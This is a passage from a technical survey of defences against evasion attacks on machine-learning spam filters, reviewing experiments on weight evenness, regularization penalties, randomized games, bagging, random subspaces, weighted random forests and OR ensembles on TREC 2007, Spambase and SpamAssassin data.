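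Dekel and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20% of the labels at random, and then added two features that each matched the label exactly. A standard support vector machine made no errors when one of these two features was missing from the test data, but its error rate rose to 47.7%, close to chance, when both were missing. It had put nearly all its weight on them. The linear program's error rate was 22%, close to the best possible result. It had the advantage of a budget, N, of 20, exactly enough to delete both features, which had an importance of 10 each.

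The email test used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 messages described by 57 features, mostly word counts. The simulated attacker knew the filter's weights. For each message, he deleted the features that contributed most to the correct verdict per unit of importance, until he reached a limit on the total importance deleted. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it may not find the most damaging deletions when features differ in importance. Over ten random splits of the data, both new algorithms beat the standard support vector machine but did no better than the method of Globerson and Roweis. On two collections of handwritten digits, they beat both of these methods. Dekel and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and so provide more spare evidence over which to spread the weight, whereas 57 email features leave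 little to gain. They do not discuss accuracy on unaltered mail separately.

A real vocabulary has many overlapping words and may offer more of this spare evidence than Spambase does. But the success on digits also depended on the importance values, which Dekel and colleagues calculated from how informative each feature was on its own. When they set all the values to 1 on one of the digit collections, even a small budget ruined every classifier, including theirs. They defended unequal values by pointing out that an engineer could fit more reliable sensors for the most important pixels. Important words in a spam message can't be protected this way, because a spammer can misspell "pills" as easily as "order". The values on Spambase were nearly equal, so the assumption made little difference there.

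In a second set of tests, the attacker replaced features with random noise instead of deleting them, and the results on Spambase were similar. Random noise doesn't simulate good-word insertion, because a spammer who inserts words chooses the ones that help him most.

Dekel and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error rate on new messages after the worst permitted deletions. The limit is the error rate on the training messages under a somewhat stricter test, plus a term that shrinks with more training messages and grows with more features. For a filter with more words than training messages, that term is too large for the limit to be useful. The researchers did not expect to stop a spammer who keeps adapting. If he spoils one feature after another, the operator eventually has to find new features and train again. They argued that a filter that spreads its weight should last longer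 before that happens.

### Shrinking the strongest words and training again

Training against deletions requires guessing how many words the spammer will delete. Kolcz and Teo proposed feature reweighting, which needs no such guess and takes less computation. It trains a first filter, uses it to rescale the features so that a few of them don't dominate, and trains a second filter on the rescaled features. This takes at most twice as much computation as ordinary training.

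Rescaling works because training penalizes large weights. Suppose the first filter gives "pills" a weight of 4, and the designer then multiplies that feature by 0.5, so that it takes the value 0.5 when the word occurs. To add 4 to the score, "pills" now needs a weight of 8, which raises its squared penalty from 16 to 64. The second filter will therefore give "pills" a smaller role unless the word is useful enough to justify the larger penalty, and words that usually occur alongside it will have to contribute more to the score. In general, multiplying feature i by a factor rᵢ changes the penalty on its effective weight from wᵢ² to (wᵢ/rᵢ)².

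Without a penalty, rescaling would not change the filter's decisions, because the algorithm would double the weight of "pills" to cancel the factor of 0.5. Rescaling also has no effect on naive Bayes with yes/no features, which only counts whether a word is present. How far to shrink each feature is a matter of judgement. If the factor for "pills" is too small, the filter may come to depend on "pharmacy" instead.

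The second filter runs as fast as an ordinary one because the designer multiplies each weight by its factor only once, and the filter then applies the products to the original yes/no features. These products are the weights that matter to a spammer, so any measure of evenness must use them and not the weights from the second round of training, which may be perfectly even when the products are not.

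Feature reweighting penalises reliance on strong words, whatever the attack. This suits a designer who does not know what spammers will do, but the method does not tie how much it shrinks the weights to a particular number of changes. Demontis and colleagues later objected that the case for even weights in this line of work, including Kolcz and Teo's averaging method, rested on heuristic criteria, so it was unclear when even weights would be effective, let alone the best choice.

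### Penalizing or capping the largest weight

Demontis and colleagues took their answer from the theory of robust optimization, which favours a penalty on the largest weight when the attacker makes few but large changes. To test it, they trained five support vector machines that differed only in the penalty. One had the standard squared penalty, one penalized the largest weight, and one penalized the sum of the absolute weights. The other two used mixtures, of which the more interesting is what they called the octagonal penalty:

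(1 − ρ) × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + ρ × M

Here M is again the largest absolute weight, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The first part pushes the weights of weak words to exactly zero, while the second keeps any remaining weight from growing much larger than the rest. A designer can lower ρ to get a smaller, faster filter or raise it to get more protection against attacks.

The messages came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. Demontis and colleagues took the vocabulary from the first 5,000 messages and kept the 200 words that best separated the two classes. They drew 500 legitimate and 500 spam messages at random, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. The simulated spammer had full knowledge of the filter and could add or remove any words, up to a set number. Unlike the earlier deletion tests, this covered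 both good-word insertion and bad-word obfuscation.

As the attack strength increased, AUC10% fell most slowly for the filter with the penalty on the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues concluded that such filters can "drastically" outperform standard support vector machines against attacks of this kind. The same filter did best in their test on malicious PDF files. That test suits the theory particularly well because the features were counts of 114 keywords, and an attacker who may add the same keyword many times can concentrate mostly on the one whose weight helps him most.

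A filter trained with a penalty on its largest weight has low sparsity, meaning that few of its weights are exactly zero, so it has to store and add up nearly all of them. This hardly matters on a mail server but may matter on a phone or an embedded device, which Demontis and colleagues had in mind. Filters trained with the octagonal penalty were much sparser and still withstood attack reasonably well.

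The effect on unaltered mail is harder to judge because of how they chose the settings. For each spam filter they picked the settings that maximized

AUC + 0.2E + 0.1S

on the training data, where AUC is the area under the whole curve, E is their own evenness score, and S is the sparsity. An increase of 0.5 in E could thus outweigh a loss of almost 0.1 in AUC, which is a lot of accuracy on ordinary mail. The rule applied to all five filters, so it also nudged the standard support vector machine towards more even weights. The advantage over a standard filter tuned only for accuracy might therefore have been larger, but so might the loss on unaltered mail.

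The filters were also much smaller than those Lowd and Meek trained on Hotmail messages. Choosing only the 200 most informative words removes much of the weak evidence that a filter with even weights is supposed to use. It also deprives the spammer of thousands of mildly good words he could otherwise insert. These effects work in opposite directions, and the experiment does not show which would be stronger in a full-sized filter.

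*Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) also reports that a suitable penalty can greatly improve the resistance of linear classifiers, based on tests on spam and malicious PDF files. It recommends that training treat missed spam and blocked legitimate mail as errors of different severity. If missed spam counts as more serious, training will tend to give spam messages wider margins, presumably at the expense of legitimate ones.

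A cap on all the weights, such as the one Dekel and colleagues used, can give the same result as a penalty on the largest weight, whatever the penalty's strength. This is because a filter that minimizes the training loss plus the penalty also has the lowest training loss among all filters whose largest weight is no bigger than its own. In practice, a cap lets the designer decide directly how far one change can move the score, whereas the effect of a penalty depends on the data.

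Sec-SVM, a support vector machine introduced in 2017 for detecting malicious Android apps, caps each weight directly. A designer can set each cap separately, with lower caps for features that are easy to change. In a spam filter, good words might get tighter caps than spammy ones. The single penalty on M makes no such distinction. But caps that are too tight, like any method that flattens the weights, may shrink the margins of spam messages enough to cancel the benefit.

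### Learners that play a game with the spammer

In the minimax approach, whatever hurts the filter helps the adversary. This is too pessimistic for spam, because a spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate mail, and disguising his own messages has drawbacks for him. Some researchers therefore gave the two sides separate goals. The filter's goal is to make few errors, and the spammer's is to get through without changing his messages too much. The researchers then train the filter by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

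In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) let both players in this game randomise their choices. The learner chooses a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set, and the attacker chooses a distribution over disguised messages. The researchers hoped that training against an attacker who varies his behaviour would be less pessimistic, so that the filter could become harder to evade without blocking as much legitimate mail.

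They compared the resulting filter with three others: a standard support vector machine, a filter from the earlier game without randomness, and an extended version of the method of Globerson and Roweis that also allows for added and rescaled features. The spam again came from TREC 2007, this time with 1,000 words as features. They trained the filters on 1,000 messages from the first 5,000 in the collection and tested them on about 2,000 from the next 5,000, so the filters faced later mail than they had learned from, as they would in practice. The attacker again had full knowledge of each filter and could change a set number of words. They measured the share of spam caught when the filter blocks 1% of legitimate mail, a stricter standard than AUC10%.

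Without an attack, all four filters caught a similar and very high share of the spam. Under attack, only the randomized game and the extended Globerson and Roweis method did better than the standard support vector machine. Rota Bulò and colleagues had not expected this. Their explanation was that these two learners had more uniform weights than the other two, so the attacker had to change more words.

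The game without randomness also simulated an attacker during training, yet its filter gained no resistance on spam. Such training is evidently not enough if the simulated attacker behaves differently from the real one. In this game, the attacker's penalty is based on the squared distance between the original message and the disguised one, so changing many features slightly adds little penalty, but a spammer cannot change a yes/no feature slightly. The randomized game used the same kind of penalty and still produced more uniform weights, for reasons that its designers left open. Secrecy cannot explain the randomized game's success, since the attacker in the test had full knowledge of the filter.

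This makes uniform weights a plausible common cause, but testing four learners on one collection of email cannot establish it. The study is also not independent of the work by Demontis and colleagues, since Biggio and Roli took part in both and both used TREC 2007. Rota Bulò and colleagues also chose each filter's settings for the best average detection across all attack strengths on a validation set. Every filter was therefore tuned against the attack it would face, which the operator of a real filter cannot do.

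On malicious PDF files the same two methods were again clearly more resistant, but this time they caught slightly fewer malicious files when nobody attacked. Rota Bulò and colleagues expected some loss of this kind. Training against a simulated attacker who makes malicious files look harmless moves the detector's boundary closer to the legitimate files, so it blocks more of them. To keep the share of legitimate files blocked at 1%, the operator has to move the boundary part of the way back, and the detector then misses more malicious files.

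## Simulated attacks on bagged and random-subspace filters

Bagging and the random subspace method could spread a linear filter's weight without changing the learning algorithm. The theory does not establish whether the averaged filter has more even weights, or whether a spammer then has to change more words to evade it. Biggio and colleagues tested both experimentally in 2010. The gains on word features were small. Bagging did best on those features but gave almost no improvement for SpamAssassin.

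### From two groups of features to many random ones

The averaging method came to spam filtering from research on language. In *Feature Bagging*, an early version of the work on strong and weak features described above, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum compared four ways to combine models trained on different groups of features. Two average the models' probabilities and two multiply them.

Multiplying is the more interesting choice for a spam filter because it can amount to averaging the weights. Suppose one logistic regression filter gives a message a 90% chance of being spam and another gives it 50%. The plain average is 70%. Multiplying means taking the geometric mean of the odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Since the score in logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds, this averages the two scores, and the combined filter is still linear. In the published version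 of their paper, Sutton and colleagues credit this combination to Smith, Cohn and Osborne, who used it in 2005 to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn accidents of its training data.

The four methods scored between 86.42% and 86.61% at finding names in newswire text, a statistical tie, so keeping the combined model linear did not measurably hurt performance. The test on noun phrases gave clearer evidence that ordinary training neglects weaker features. Lists of known names and nouns improved the combined model but not the single one.

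Kolcz and Teo applied the averaging to filters that face an attacker. They drew many subsets at random, where Sutton and colleagues had chosen two by hand. Random selection is the only practical way with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, since nobody can sort them all into competing groups. To leave a word out of one member of the ensemble, they set its value to zero in every training message, so that the member learns no weight for it. Yang and Chen (2018) report in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* that averaged logistic regression performed best of the methods Kolcz and Teo tried.

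### Three attackers and 72 kinds of ensemble

Biggio and colleagues noticed that this averaging was almost the same as the random subspace method, which already had a reputation for improving accuracy. If the method also evened out the weights, a designer might get resistance to evasion without missing more spam. They then asked whether bagging, which rests on the same principle, would also even out the weights. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) had reported preliminary experiments on this question. The journal article of the same year extends them, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

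The messages came from TREC 2007, whose 75,419 emails date from April to July of that year. Biggio and colleagues trained on the first 20,000 and tested on the next 20,000, so the test mail was later than the training mail. They split the text into words the way SpamAssassin does and kept the 20,000 words most informative about whether a message was spam. The basic filters were a support vector machine and logistic regression. For the support vector machine, they tried six values between 0.001 and 100 for C, the constant that sets how much training errors count, and chose the value with the best AUC10% in cross-validation on the training mail.

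They built ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 members. In the random subspace method, each member used 30%, 50% or 80% of the words. In bagging, each member's resample was 30%, 50% or 100% as large as the training set. This gave 18 kinds of ensemble for each basic filter. They tested every kind with word features and with SpamAssassin's tests as features, which made 72 combinations in total, and averaged the results over five random draws of each.

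The full-knowledge attacker used the exact attack described earlier, which changes the features with the largest usable weights first. To simulate partial knowledge, Biggio and colleagues scrambled the attacker's ranking by swapping 10,000 randomly chosen pairs among the 20,000 words. If a word could be picked more than once, about 37% of the words would have kept their place. To simulate an attacker with no knowledge, they shuffled the whole ranking.

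Even this last attacker knows more than his label suggests. Whatever the order of his list, the simulation lets him delete only words with positive weights and add only words with negative ones. He therefore always knows whether a word is good or bad, though not how strong it is. Lowd and Meek's spammer who added random dictionary words did not know which of them were good.

### Small gains on word features

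Without an attack, all the word filters were very accurate. The ranges in the table cover nine ensembles each.

| Word filter | AUC10% without attack | E |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic regression | 0.0994 | 0.309 |
| Bagged logistic regression | 0.0996 to 0.0997 | 0.330 to 0.346 |
| Random-subspace logistic regression | 0.0996 | 0.258 to 0.342 |
| Single support vector machine | 0.0993 | 0.233 |
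| Bagged support vector machine | 0.0995 to 0.0997 | 0.252 to 0.274 |
| Random-subspace support vector machine | 0.0992 to 0.0994 | 0.192 to 0.251 |

An AUC10% of 0.0993 means the filter missed an average of 0.7% of the spam across blocking rates up to 10%. Bagging the support vector machine cut the average to between 0.3% and 0.5%, so here the more even weights came with slightly better accuracy.

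All 18 bagged ensembles had more even weights than the corresponding single filter, but only 12 of the 18 random-subspace ensembles did. Most of the other six had five members, probably because a small ensemble with small subsets leaves some words unused. If each of five members is trained on 30% of the vocabulary, the chance that none of them uses a given word is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the averaged filter gives such a word no weight. Setting a random 17% of the weights to zero multiplies E by about 0.83. For logistic regression that would lower E from 0.309 to 0.257, and the measured value was 0.258. For the support vector machine it would give 0.194, and the measured value was 0.192. The match is probably partly luck, because averaging also changes the weights of the other words, but unused words would explain the pattern. With 20 members, fewer than one word in a thousand goes unused,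 and all six of the largest random-subspace ensembles had more even weights than the single filters.

Under the worst-case attack, bagging made both basic filters harder to evade at every setting. The random subspace method helped logistic regression slightly, except in ensembles of five members, and never helped the support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues saw a rather clear correlation between how evenly a filter spread its word weights and how well it resisted evasion, with the support vector machine as the one exception.

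The most even random-subspace version of the support vector machine had an E of 0.251 and was no harder to evade than the single filter, whose E was 0.233. Two of the bagged versions had an E of 0.252 and were harder to evade. A difference of 0.001 in E cannot explain why these two were harder to evade. The bagged filters may have kept wider margins relative to their largest weights. That ratio determines how many changes an attacker needs, but Biggio and colleagues did not measure margins.

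The gains were also small in absolute terms. A full-knowledge attacker could cut AUC10% to 0.08, where the filter misses a fifth of the spam on average, by changing fewer than 20 words per message. This was true of both the single logistic regression filter and its ensembles, so the ensembles cannot have added more than a few words to the spammer's work at that point. The choice of learning algorithm affected the evenness of the weights more than bagging did, since the best bagged support vector machine still had less even weights than plain logistic regression.

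It is also unclear how much of the benefit required an ensemble. Biggio and colleagues had tuned C for accuracy on unaltered mail, and they compared the ensembles only with single filters trained in the ordinary way. Lowd and Meek's result with retrained logistic regression suggests that a single filter with a stronger penalty on large weights might have done as well. Bagging may have strengthened this penalty by accident. A support vector machine trained on 30% of the messages sums errors over fewer messages, so if C stays the same, the penalty on the weights has more influence. Consistent with this, the bagged support vector machines with the smallest resamples had the most even weights. With 20 members, E was 0.274 for resamples of 30%, 0.265 for 50% and 0.252 for full-sized ones.

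### How much an attacker's ignorance is worth

Biggio and colleagues report results for the two less informed attackers only against ensembles of ten classifiers, each trained on half the words or on a resample half the size of the training set. The attacker with partial knowledge had to change more than 60 words to cut the AUC10% of the logistic regression filters to 0.08, and the attacker with no knowledge had to change more than 400.

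The first of these figures is roughly what one would expect from the scrambling, because an attacker with only 37% of the strongest words still in place on his list has to make nearly three changes for each one that matters. Depriving the attacker of an accurate ranking protected the filter much better than any of the ensembles did, but the protection lasts only until he improves his ranking by probing the filter.

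Both ensemble methods slightly improved logistic regression against the two less informed attackers, though the results varied more from one draw to the next than under the worst-case attack. Bagging also helped the support vector machine against both attackers, but random subspaces helped it only against the attacker with no knowledge.

### SpamAssassin's tests

Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment on SpamAssassin 3.2.5, with its yes/no tests as the features. About half of the tests matched no TREC 2007 email, which left 549. They used the first 10,000 emails to train SpamAssassin's word filter, whose output some of the tests use. They then trained the test weights on the next 20,000 emails and measured performance on the 20,000 after that. They included the hand-adjusted default weights for comparison.

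| Weights for SpamAssassin's tests | AUC10% without attack | E |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 0.0974 | 0.601 |
| Single logistic regression | 0.0984 | 0.200 |
| Logistic regression, 20 random subsets of 30% | 0.0977 | 0.287 |
| Logistic regression, 20 full-sized resamples | 0.0983 | 0.206 |
| Single support vector machine | 0.0983 | 0.147 |
| Support vector machine, 20 random subsets of 30% | 0.0968 | 0.434 |
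| Support vector machine, 20 random subsets of 80% | 0.0982 | 0.207 |
| Support vector machine, 20 full-sized resamples | 0.0985 | 0.162 |

The default weights were three to four times as even as the learned ones but less accurate on unaltered mail, where the filter missed 2.6% of the spam on average, compared with 1.6% for logistic regression. Biggio and colleagues concluded that the developers' adjustments, which are meant to make the filter more robust, make the weights much more even than a learning algorithm alone does.

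This time the random subspace method evened out the weights at every setting. In the most extreme case it nearly tripled the E of the support vector machine, from 0.147 to 0.434, but the share of spam missed rose from 1.7% to 3.2%. The default weights had a higher E and missed less spam. Larger subsets reduced accuracy less. With 80% of the tests in each subset, E rose to 0.207 and AUC10% fell by only 0.0001, although E differed a good deal between the five draws. Bagging had little effect, changing E by at most 0.01 in either direction for logistic regression and by about 0.02 for the support vector machine.

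Resistance to the worst-case attack showed the same pattern. The random-subspace ensembles were almost always harder to evade than the single filters, while the bagged ensembles were about as hard to evade. The default weights were much harder to evade than the learned weights of either single filter. At high attack strengths, however, the random-subspace ensembles did as well as the default weights, and occasionally better, although their weights were less even, so E was again only a rough guide to resistance.

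The results were different when the attacker knew less. The single filters resisted an attacker with partial knowledge about as well as the default weights did, and resisted one with no knowledge better, even though the default weights were at least three times as evenly spread. Biggio and colleagues concluded that the results for the less informed attackers confirmed the link between evenness and resistance. That is a reasonable interpretation of the results for their ensembles, but the results for the default weights contradict it.

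Evenness should matter less here because a spammer who picks features at random lowers the score, on average, by the mean of the usable weights, however the total is divided among them. In the earlier example of a concentrated and an even filter, each with ten spammy words and a score of 10, a random deletion lowers either filter's score by 1 point on average. The concentrated filter is more vulnerable only if the spammer knows which words to delete first. A designer who is confident that spammers cannot learn the ranking of the weights therefore has little reason to give up accuracy for even weights, but few designers could be confident of that after Lowd and Meek's probing attacks.

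### Why bagging and random subspaces changed places

Bagging did slightly better than random subspaces on word features but clearly worse on SpamAssassin's tests. Biggio and colleagues attribute the difference to nine of the 549 tests, which report the output of SpamAssassin's own word filter. These separate spam from legitimate mail far better than the other tests, so a filter trained on all the tests gives them most of the weight.

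Random subsets split up this group. If each member uses 30% of the tests, it has between two and three of the nine on average. Nearly half of the members have two or fewer, and about one in 25 has none. These members have to put weight on the other tests, and averaging carries that weight into the final filter. With subsets of 80%, almost every member has six or more of the nine and needs little else. Smaller subsets therefore made SpamAssassin's weights more even, but they also gave the members worse evidence.

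Bagging cannot separate the strong tests in this way. It trains every member on all nine, so each member comes to rely on them, and so does the average.

In the word filters, no small group of features dominates to the same extent. Even without an ensemble, these filters had more even weights than the learned SpamAssassin filters, so random subsets had less to correct. The vocabulary also contains many rare words, whose weights bagging should influence most. Biggio and colleagues do not test whether it does, and they say that their results could not clearly explain the effect of the ensemble settings. In their conclusion, they mistakenly say that larger resamples made the weights more even only in the word filters. According to their own tables, this happened with SpamAssassin's tests, while evenness in the word filters stayed level or fell.

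A designer could still conclude from the comparison that if a few features have most of the weight and the attacker can change them, leaving them out of some members is more promising than bagging. Bagging is safer if the evidence is already spread over thousands of words, but there is less to gain.

### From feature lists to emails

Against a linear filter, the simulated worst-case attack finds the most damaging features to change, so no other choice of features could have erased the gains that Biggio and colleagues measured. Many evasion experiments lack this assurance, and their defences may look good only because the simulated attacker was weak. The assurance covers attackers who can change a limited number of features, where every change counts equally, in messages like those of 2007.

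The simulated attacker changed lists of ones and zeros rather than actual emails. This is a tolerable simplification for words, because adding a word to an email changes one feature from 0 to 1, and misspelling a word already there changes one from 1 to 0. However, the simulation overstates the spammer's power by letting him remove any word, including those the offer needs to make sense.

The simplification is harder to accept for SpamAssassin. To change the verdict of a word filter, a spammer may have to change many words in the message, yet the simulation counts this as one change. Conversely, a single edit may alter the results of several tests. The number of changed tests is therefore a poor measure of the spammer's work, and a filter that looks fragile because it depends on nine tests may be harder to beat than the curves suggest.

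All 72 kinds of ensemble were trained on a single split of one email collection. The five repetitions show how much the results depend on the random draws of words and messages, but not how much they would differ on mail from another year or provider. Because the results are in AUC10%, they also don't show whether the gains hold at the very low rates of blocking legitimate mail that a provider would want.

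### A forest that avoids its most exposed features

Yang and Chen looked for the same weakness in the random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that vote. A random forest combines both kinds of randomness, since each tree trains on a resample of the messages and the algorithm chooses the feature for each question from a random subset. Even so, many of the trees used the same features. Yang and Chen trained 100 trees on Spambase, the small email collection with 57 features that Dekel and colleagues had also used, and found that 9 features appeared in at least 80 trees and 22 in at least half. The same features recur because the algorithm still picks the most useful one available at each question.

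Their weighted random forest makes those features less likely to win. It first trains an ordinary forest and uses it to measure how exposed each feature is. For a question in a tree, the measure is

d = |p₁ − p₂| × q

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of spam among the training messages on the two sides of the question, and q is the share of all training messages that reach it. If 55% of messages reach a question about the dollar sign, and the messages on one side are 90% spam and those on the other 10%, d is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. A feature's overall score is its highest d in each tree, averaged over the trees. A feature therefore scores high if it appears in many trees and moves many messages from probable spam to probable legitimate mail when it changes.

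The algorithm then trains a second forest in which it multiplies the usefulness of each feature by

e^(−r × d / c)

where c is the cost of changing the feature and r sets the strength of the penalty. With r = 1.5 and c = 1, a feature with a d of 0.44 keeps about half of its usefulness, and one with a d of 0.01 keeps almost all of it. This is close in spirit to Kolcz and Teo's feature reweighting, and it can fail in the same way. When Yang and Chen set r too high, the forest turned to features that had been safe before and made them the new weak points, and the number of changes an attacker needed levelled off and then began to fall.

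A second version adds randomness when the filter is in use. It groups the trees into clusters that share few exposed features and draws a few trees at random from each cluster for every incoming message. On Spambase, the best setting was five trees from each of ten clusters.

The simulated attacker learned by trial and error which features to change. He took a spam message that the filter blocked and changed randomly chosen features to their average value in legitimate mail until the filter accepted it. He repeated this for 50 messages and ranked the features by how often each was the last one changed before acceptance. He then changed features in that order in other spam. A better-informed attacker could practise on all the spam in the test set, including the messages he was about to send.

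When the attacker could change four features, 64% of the spam got past the ordinary forest and 35% got past the forest with weighting and random selection. With no limit on changes, an attacker with partial knowledge had to change an average of 4.1 features to evade the ordinary forest and 8.9 to evade the forest with weighting and random selection. The weighted forest without random selection came second in most comparisons, so weighting alone accounts for only part of these gains. Both new forests caught nearly as much unaltered spam as the ordinary one. Every method blocked less than 10% of legitimate mail, but Yang and Chen did not hold that rate equal across methods, so small differences in the share of spam caught are hard to interpret.

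They also tested Kolcz and Teo's averaged logistic regression, which was easier to evade than both new forests. They did not test an unaveraged logistic regression filter, so the result does not show whether averaging helps.

Doubling the number of changes is a larger effect than any Biggio and colleagues found, but the evidence for it is weaker. Sorting features by weight gives the best possible attack on a linear filter, but this method doesn't work for trees. Yang and Chen's simulated attack changes features in the same fixed order for every message. It did better than a greedy alternative they tried, but a stronger attack may well exist. Random selection is also better suited to their test than to email, because a spammer sends the same message to thousands of people. If a different set of trees classifies each copy, some copies of a borderline message will get through without further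 changes.

Yang and Chen prove one limit that holds for any attack. Changing a feature can alter a tree's vote for spam only if the feature lies on a path through the tree that ends in a spam verdict. Each feature therefore has a count, which is the number of trees where it lies on such a path. If the counts of any k features add up to at most t, then k changes can remove at most t spam votes. Those changes cannot get a message past the filter if its spam votes exceed half by at least t.

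For an ordinary forest, this guarantee is very weak. A message that all 100 trees classify as spam has 50 votes to spare, but changing a single feature that lies on such paths in 80 trees could remove 80. Drawing five trees from each of ten clusters leaves 50 trees and at most 25 votes to spare. If every feature stayed within one cluster, each change could remove at most five votes, and a unanimous spam verdict would hold after five changes. If features were spread over six clusters, one change could remove 30 votes and there would be no guarantee. Yang and Chen calculate the bound only for a three-tree example, so they don't show how many changes it covers on Spambase.

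## Ensembles in which the spammer must get past every member

When an ensemble averages its members' scores, a spammer can get a message through even though some members still classify it as spam. An ensemble can instead use an OR combination, which blocks a message whenever at least one member classifies it as spam, so the spammer must get past every member. Snort, an open-source program that looks for attacks in network traffic, uses this rule and raises an alarm if a packet of data matches any of its tests.

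Suppose a single filter has one strong test worth 4 points and several weak tests worth 1 point each, and blocks messages that score 5 or more. A spam message that matches the strong test and four weak ones scores 8. If the spammer evades the strong test, the score drops to 4 and the message gets through after one change.

An ensemble could divide the tests between two members. One has only the strong test and blocks every message that matches it. The other has the weak tests and blocks any message that matches three or more. The spammer then needs three changes instead of one, because he must evade the strong test and also two weak tests, to lower the second member's score from 4 to 2.

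The ensemble also blocks more legitimate mail. A newsletter that matches three weak tests scores 3, so the single filter delivers it but the second member blocks it. The operator can protect the newsletter by raising the second member's threshold to 4, but then the spammer needs only two changes. At a threshold of 5, the second member no longer catches the original spam, and the spammer again needs only one change.

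### Why more members block more legitimate mail

If N members make their mistakes independently and each blocks a share f of legitimate mail, the ensemble blocks

1 − (1 − f)^N

Ten members that each block 1% of legitimate mail together block 9.6% of it. To keep the total at 1%, the operator has to set each member to block only about 0.1%. Each member then misses more spam, and the spammer needs fewer changes to get past it.

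An OR combination can therefore make evasion easier, particularly when no test is much stronger than the others. For example, a filter might have twelve equally weighted tests, each of which matches 10% of legitimate messages independently of the rest, and a spam message might match eight of them, four in each half of the list.

| Design | Changes needed to evade | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
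| One filter, blocks at 4 matches out of 12 | 5 | 2.6% |
| Two members, each blocks at 2 matches out of 6 | 6 | 21.5% |
| Two members, each blocks at 3 matches out of 6 | 4 | 3.1% |

The ensemble forces a spammer to make more changes than the single filter does only at a threshold that no mail provider would accept. At the stricter threshold, it is easier to evade than the single filter, even though it blocks slightly more legitimate mail.

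*Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) analyses a larger version of this problem, assuming 300 independent tests that each match 25% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail. It compares a single filter with OR ensembles of two to five members, and reports that the ensembles were less accurate on unaltered mail but harder to evade. The second finding is difficult to reproduce from the paper's assumptions. If both kinds of error count equally and the operator chooses the thresholds that minimize them, a direct calculation gives an average of about 16 changes to evade the single filter and about 12 to evade a two-member ensemble.

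The OR rule is more likely to work when one piece of evidence outweighs the rest, as in the example with the strong test. In SpamAssassin, that evidence is the word filter's output, which nine of the tests report.

### SpamAssassin's tests split over three or eleven classifiers

In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) compared a support vector machine that used the results of 549 SpamAssassin tests as inputs with two OR ensembles. Each ensemble contained the word filter and either two or ten support vector machines, for a total of three or eleven members. They divided the remaining tests at random among the ensemble's support vector machines. They trained the support vector machines on 2,000 emails from TREC 2007 and tested everything on 55,419 later ones, repeating the experiment five times.

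To limit how much legitimate mail was blocked, they tuned each member as if blocking a legitimate message were a thousand times as bad as missing a spam message. For the single filter, they used a factor of one hundred. They also discarded any random split of the tests that produced an ensemble blocking more than 1% of legitimate training mail.

The attacker had full knowledge of the filter and could switch off any test that a spam message matched, with every test treated as equally hard to switch off. When he could switch off one test per message, the single filter missed about 70% of the spam, while the ensembles missed between 35% and 45%. The ensembles' hardness of evasion was up to twice that of the single filter. On unaltered mail, however, the ensembles blocked more legitimate mail and missed more spam. Their weighted error, 100 times the share of legitimate mail blocked plus the share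 of spam missed, was two to three times that of the single filter.

The companion paper reports a similar experiment on the same emails, with ensembles of three and ten members and thresholds set so that each member blocked less than 1% of legitimate mail.

| Design | Spam missed without attack | Legitimate mail blocked | Hardness of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single filter | 3.6% | 0.61% | 1.37 |
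| Three members | 5.2% | 0.62% | 3.01 |
| Ten members | 5.7% | 0.97% | 3.25 |

By the same cost formula, the three-member ensemble is only 4% worse than the single filter here, and the ten-member ensemble is 59% worse. How much worse an OR combination scores evidently depends a good deal on how the operator sets the thresholds. Three members look like a better choice than ten in this experiment, since adding the other seven raises the hardness of evasion by only 0.24 and blocks about 50% more legitimate mail.

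The way SpamAssassin reports its word filter's output probably explains why the single filter collapsed and why the extra members helped little. Each of the nine tests covers a different range of that output, so a message can match only one. By switching off that test, the attacker removes the word filter's whole contribution to the sum. In the first experiment's three-member ensemble, the other two members had learned to recognize spam without the word filter, so they could still catch the message. Adding more members helps little once the word filter, the strongest evidence, has its own member, because they only divide the weaker evidence further.

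These attackers only removed signs of spam. An OR combination should also help against good-word insertion in a word filter where each member scores a separate group of words. Adding "meeting" to a message changes the score of only the member whose vocabulary includes it, so the spammer has to find good words for every member that flags the message. But he can append them all to the same message, and neither experiment measured how many he would need.

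### Adding new tests while the spammer adapts

In their second experiment, Biggio and colleagues enlarged the ensemble by adding tests for new signs of spam, as filter maintainers do when spammers find a new trick. SpamAssassin added the new tests' scores to its usual sum rather than giving each test a veto, and its weights and threshold stayed the same throughout.

The researchers used a game that Dalvi and others had proposed in 2004, in which the filter and the spammer take turns and each tries to maximise its average payoff. The spammer earns 1 point for every spam message that gets through, or 5 points in a second version. To disguise a message, the spammer gives up one point for each point he changes in the scores of the individual tests. The smallest loss that gets a message through is therefore its total score minus the threshold. With SpamAssassin's default threshold of 5, the spammer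 gains by disguising a message that scores less than 6 in the first version, or less than 10 in the second. Under these rules, even weights give no protection, because the spammer loses the same amount by removing 4 points from one test as by removing 1 point from each of four.

The filter scores 1 point for each correct classification. According to the chapter's text, it loses 10 points for blocking a legitimate message and 1 for missing a spam message, but the printed formula swaps these two penalties.

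The researchers started with 119 tests, including the nine from the word filter, and added 100 at a time until there were 619. SpamAssassin's documentation did not date the tests, so they added them in alphabetical order. After each addition, they measured how well the enlarged filter worked against the spammer's existing disguises. Then they let the spammer work out the best disguises for the new version and measured again.

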